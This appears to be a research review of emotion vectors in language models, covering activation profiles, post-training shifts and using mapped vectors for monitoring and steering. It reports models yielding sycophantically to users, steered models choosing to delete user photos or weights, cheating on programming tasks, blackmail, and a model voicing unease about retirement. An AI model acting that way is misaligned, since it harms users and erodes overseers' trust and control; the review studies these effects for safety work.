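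An activation profile shows how strongly each emotion vector is active while a model processes particular texts. To measure it, researchers run the texts through the model and compute, for each emotion,

reading for joy = average over texts of cos(joy vector, activation on that text)

With 171 emotions, the profile is a list of 171 readings, and researchers can compare two profiles by correlating the lists. A base model and its tuned version share coordinates, so researchers can use one set of vectors to read both. Models from different families each need their own set. A profile also depends on which texts are used and which tokens are read within them, so two published profiles may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

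### Qwen and Llama under pressure

Jeong's contrast between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose similarity tables correlate at .81, rests on only ten scenarios. In each, the model first answered a factual question correctly, then a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer for five increasingly forceful turns. Qwen gave in eight times and Llama twice.

If the two models were equally likely to give in, a gap this large would occur about 2 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because Jeong chose this pair because their behaviour contrasted most sharply. Qwen also has half as many parameters, so lower confidence in the facts may explain why it gave in more often. Llama followed formatting instructions, such as answering in exactly three sentences, better than Qwen did (.85 against .61 on the tasks each could do), so it isn't simply less compliant overall.

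Jeong concludes that the difference arises in later processing that uses the shared arrangement. This is plausible but untested. The similarity tables come from short descriptive passages, so they don't show which emotions were active during the arguments.

Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it is worth measuring how active each model's emotion vectors are. Sofroniew and colleagues used scenarios in which a user criticises Claude's earlier answer and Claude can either stand by it or give in. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic (more likely to agree with the user inappropriately), and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. If Qwen's "loving" vector were more active than Llama's when a user pushes back, that could explain why the two models behave differently even though their emotion geometries match. Recording the activations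 of both models' emotion vectors at each turn would show whether they differ, and steering both models would show whether that difference affects behaviour.

### What post-training changed in Claude

The Claude study compared activation profiles before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The team measured activations in both versions using the finished model's emotion vectors, at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. This is a good place to measure because readings there predict the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of .87) than readings at the end of the user's message (.59).

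The profiles before and after post-training correlated at .83 on neutral prompts and .67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered those for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. Overall, the model moved towards calmer and less pleasant emotions. Many of these vectors point in similar directions, so the increases in several gloomy emotions are largely the same finding.

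Some replies changed to match. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the base model replied that it would accept the decision. The finished model wrote that there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete, and its "brooding" reading was much higher. When told that it was basically perfect, the finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The team picked these examples from prompts with large shifts, so they don't show how often a reply's tone changes.

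The shift from the base model's readings to the finished model's was almost the same for neutral and challenging prompts (r = .90). Sofroniew and colleagues take this to mean that post-training applies a consistent change whatever the context. Post-training could produce this result simply by adding one fixed vector to the activation at the colon, which would shift every prompt's readings in roughly the same way. The vector could represent a more sombre assistant, but it could also partly reflect the colon's new role, since it now always marks the start of the assistant's turn. Steering the base model with the average difference at that token would help to tell these explanations apart. If its replies became more sombre, the difference would carry emotional tone and not just formatting.

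### The same comparison in Gemma 2

Hollowell ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2, using 500 neutral dialogues and averaging over every token from the 50th onwards. He applied each tuned model's vectors to both that model and its base model.

| Correlation | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and tuned profiles | .997 | .999 | .999 |
| Base and tuned profiles, centred | .83 | −.12 | .95 |
| Tuning shift and Claude's shift | −.24 | .23 | .03 |

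The near-perfect agreement in the first row comes largely from each model's average activation, which contributes to every reading. When Hollowell subtracted each model's average over the 500 dialogues before taking the cosines, the agreement disappeared at 9B.

The −.12 comes from centred profiles, which measure how lopsided the dialogues are around their average rather than how active an emotion usually is, so it isn't good evidence of a major change in which emotions are active. Once the average has been subtracted, the activations sum to zero, so averaging them would give zero for every emotion. The profile differs from zero only because a cosine divides each activation by its length. Suppose there is only one coordinate and three dialogues, with centred activations of −1, −1 and 2, which average zero. Dividing each by its length gives −1, −1 and 1, which average −.33.

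A few coordinates can dominate what is left. At 9B, dropping the coordinate that varies most across dialogues raises the correlation from −.12 to .77, and dropping two raises it to .92. Neither the −.12 at 9B nor the .95 at 27B is good evidence about what tuning did to emotion activations. A more informative test would use the centred readings for each dialogue to check whether the dialogues that most activate "nervous" in the base model also do so in the tuned one.

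The shifts, which Hollowell calculated without centring, are easier to interpret. The shifts at 2B and 9B correlate at .54, while the 27B shift correlates with them at only .23 and .17. At 27B, tuning lowered the readings most for emotions such as nostalgic, regretful and guilty, and raised them most for resigned, docile, indifferent and several kinds of anxiety. So tuning changed the activation of emotions differently at different sizes within one family, even though the geometry is almost identical at every size.

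These shifts are small, though, ranging from about .005 to .015 on the cosine scale when averaged over emotions and over each third of the layers. At every size, the layers fall into an early and a late group, and shifts in one group are almost unrelated to shifts in the other. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar division in Claude. Hollowell's chosen layer is in the early group at 2B and in the late group at 9B and 27B. This difference could explain some of the mismatch between 2B and 27B, but not the mismatch between 9B and 27B.

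Hollowell also tested whether the 27B shift holds for other texts. He predicted that tuning would lower five emotion readings, including regretful, remorseful and guilty, on twelve new scenarios. All five fell, but the combined result for those three narrowly missed significance (p = .056), and only jealous and nostalgic were among the ten largest decreases on both sets of texts. Because the shift varies this much between texts in one model, its lack of correlation with Claude's shift doesn't show that Google's and Anthropic's tuning had different effects. The two studies also used different texts, tokens and vectors.

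### A pain direction in 25 models

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a single direction representing pain, in a broad sense that includes grief, humiliation and being forced to act against one's values. They tested 25 open models, including 11 base models, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The pain direction was computed from 200 sentences, half describing painful situations and half serving as controls. The controls covered fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the activation was taken at the colon. The pain direction is the average activation on the painful sentences minus the average on the controls, after removing the directions along which the controls vary most.

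Their main score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen painful sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen control, so guessing would give .5. The scores ranged from .87 to .98 for sentences built from a rigid template and from .93 to 1.00 for more natural ones. They were only slightly lower on sentences not used to make the direction (.85 to .94 and .91 to 1.00, respectively). Model size and instruction tuning made little difference.

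A high score in every model shows that each contains information that separates these sentences, but not that pain has the same place in every model's emotion geometry. The team measured how close the pain direction is to those for fear, sadness and other states, so a natural next step would be to compare these cosine similarities between models. A high score is also fairly easy to get, since two directions that seem to represent somewhat different things both separated pain from the controls. The templated sentences gave a direction associated with words such as "torture" and "burning", while the natural ones gave a direction associated with "shame", "worthless" and "rejected".

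The direction responds to more than injury. In every model, sentences in which someone is hurt but feels no pain scored well below the painful sentences, though above all the other controls. After these sentences, the models still gave "pain" about 50 times the next-word probability they gave it after ordinary controls.

It is harder to tell whether the direction marks pain that a text describes or a state of the model itself. Base models separate the sentences equally well, which favours the first reading, because they haven't been trained to play an assistant who could be in pain. Most of the sentences also consist of a narrator's words followed by a request to name a feeling, so the direction may represent what the narrator is about to say.

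Tagliabue and colleagues' best evidence for the second reading comes from 420 conversation scenarios. The pain direction was active when someone directed harm at the model, but not when the model observed a user's suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. All the directions came from sentences ending in "I feel:", so that ending alone can't explain the contrast.

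Vocabulary might explain some of this difference. The words "fear" and "concern" are at the opposite end of the pain direction from "worthless" and "rejected". A model preparing a concerned reply to a suffering user would therefore tend to score low, and one facing insults or accusations of failure would tend to score high, even if the direction had nothing to do with the model itself. Claude's emotion vectors also distinguish the current speaker from the other party, but they do this for any two characters. A useful control would be to have the model write the part of a fictional character who is being insulted. If the pain direction were as active as when the model itself is insulted, it would represent the current speaker's pain and not specifically the model's.

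Adding the direction to neutral prompts made the models express vague discomfort and then, at higher strengths, worthlessness and failure. The team also gave Qwen 2.5 models a choice of buttons, some of which deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Models steered or fine-tuned towards pain chose these harmful buttons in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent for unsteered models. In the 32B model, steering left accuracy on factual questions unchanged, so the harmful choices weren't simply due to a general loss of ability. Random vectors of the same length and a fear vector had much weaker effects.

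This shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not in the way pain would be expected to. An animal in pain tries to end it, whereas the steered models chose the harmful buttons even when these offered no relief. The 32B model picked a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94 percent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues think that steering disrupts harm avoidance more than it prompts attempts to escape. Alternatively, a direction associated with guilt and worthlessness may make the model write as a self-destructive character.

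### Distress in Gemma's replies

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured how often models express distress in their replies, focusing on Google's Gemma and Gemini families. They then made such replies less frequent with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt.

If a short course of training can make a model express less distress, then its family doesn't fix how much distress it expresses. Gemma's emotion geometry would probably survive such training, since Hollowell found that instruction tuning, a much broader process, barely changed it in Gemma 2. But Soligo and colleagues studied Gemma 3, so someone would need to extract emotion vectors before and after the retraining to confirm this.

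A model may also give fewer distressed replies without any drop in activity along the "desperate" or "afraid" vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "desperate" on an impossible programming task, it cheated more, but its written reasoning contained no clear signs of desperation. Retraining that changes only a model's wording could make it sound calm without changing its activation profile or any behaviour that depends on that profile. Measuring the profile before and after retraining would show whether this had happened.

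### What a stable property would require

A model's emotion geometry is stable in the sense that its weights are fixed. Saying that a model is anxious or easily distressed is a stronger claim and needs other kinds of evidence.

The result should first hold up with other texts and other reasonable measurement methods. Claude's shift after post-training partly meets this standard. It was similar on neutral and challenging prompts, but the team used one set of vectors and one token throughout. In the 27B Gemma model, the five emotions Hollowell named in advance shifted in the same direction on new scenarios, but the overall ranking changed. Testing Qwen and Llama with new questions and differently worded pushback would show whether the gap of eight scenarios to two is typical.

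A lasting emotional state would also have to persist through a conversation, and the activations of Claude's emotion vectors mostly don't. Activations at the end of the user's message and at the start of Claude's turn are nearly uncorrelated (r = .11) when the message and the reply call for different emotions.

Some emotional context does carry over to later text. In one test, two versions of a user's message described an anniversary party in identical words, but one began by saying the user's marriage had been really good lately and the other that it had been really hard. In later layers, the "happy" vector stayed somewhat more active throughout the party description in the good version, and the difference became pronounced just before the reply. In another test, a text said that one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When the text mentioned either person again, the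 vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers.

This pattern suggests that the model retrieves emotion representations when they are needed instead of keeping them constantly active. A transformer can do this because attention gives it access to information stored at earlier tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues with hidden emotions to try to find an emotion that a character feels continuously, even while talking about something else. The classifier did worst when the emotion was unexpressed and the topic neutral. They did not count it as evidence of a persistent state because it seemed to have overfitted. They suggest that any such state is either represented non-linearly or stored implicitly in the information that attention retrieves.

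A model can behave consistently even if it retrieves the relevant emotion from earlier text each time it replies. If a user is cruel at the start of a conversation, the model can attend to those messages before every later reply and sound hurt each time, with no emotion vector active in between. Researchers could test for a more persistent emotional state by running two conversations that differ only in an early exchange and then contain the same long, neutral task. If the emotion profiles still differed at the end, they could block attention from the last tokens to the early exchange. A remaining difference would mean that the tokens in between had carried the emotion forward.

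Finally, the representation has to affect behaviour in the way we would expect from the emotion. The evidence for this is best for Claude's vectors, since steering with them changed its preferences and how often it cheated. The pain direction affects behaviour strongly, but not in the way we would expect from pain. Hollowell didn't steer the Gemma 2 models, so his results can't show whether their emotion vectors affect what they write.

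### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

If two models share an emotion geometry, a fitted map can convert one model's "desperate" vector into the other's coordinates. A developer could use the converted vector to monitor or steer the second model without collecting thousands of new stories. How well this works depends partly on the map's accuracy. If a mapped vector has length 1 and a cosine of c with the correct vector, its component along the correct direction is c, and its perpendicular component has length √(1 − c²).

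In Hollowell's map from the 2B to the 27B base model, mapped vectors have a typical cosine of .97 with the target direction, so their perpendicular component is .24 of their length. The vectors that Xing and colleagues mapped between two vision-language models had cosines of only .40 to .55, so their perpendicular component was .84 to .92 of their length. Those vectors could still steer the second model, probably because most of the perpendicular component lay in directions with little effect on emotion. A component that large is riskier for monitoring than for steering, because something unrelated to the emotion could trigger an alarm.

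Mapping an emotion direction accurately from one model to another doesn't give a monitor the right threshold. Emotion vectors are differences from an average, so a map fitted to them contains no information about the second model's average activation. In Gemma 2, the average activation accounts for much of every raw reading. A reading that indicates unusual desperation in one model could be normal in another, so a developer would need to recalibrate the monitor on ordinary text.

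Steering strengths are similarly hard to compare between models. Sofroniew and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the typical length of Claude's activations, which adjusts for differences in scale. The effect of a given strength can still vary for other reasons, as it may have between Sun and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models. Too much steering can also change the kind of behaviour. Steering Claude towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, but at 0.1 the model often revealed the secret to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail.

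Transfer is easier between a base model and its tuned version because no map is needed. To test transfer between families convincingly, researchers could steer the second model with a vector mapped from the first, with the second model's own vector for the same emotion, and with a random vector of the same length, each at several strengths. The transfer would have worked if the first two vectors changed the second model's behaviour in the same way and the random one didn't. Steering the first model with its own vector for that emotion would then show whether the emotion also affects behaviour similarly in both models.
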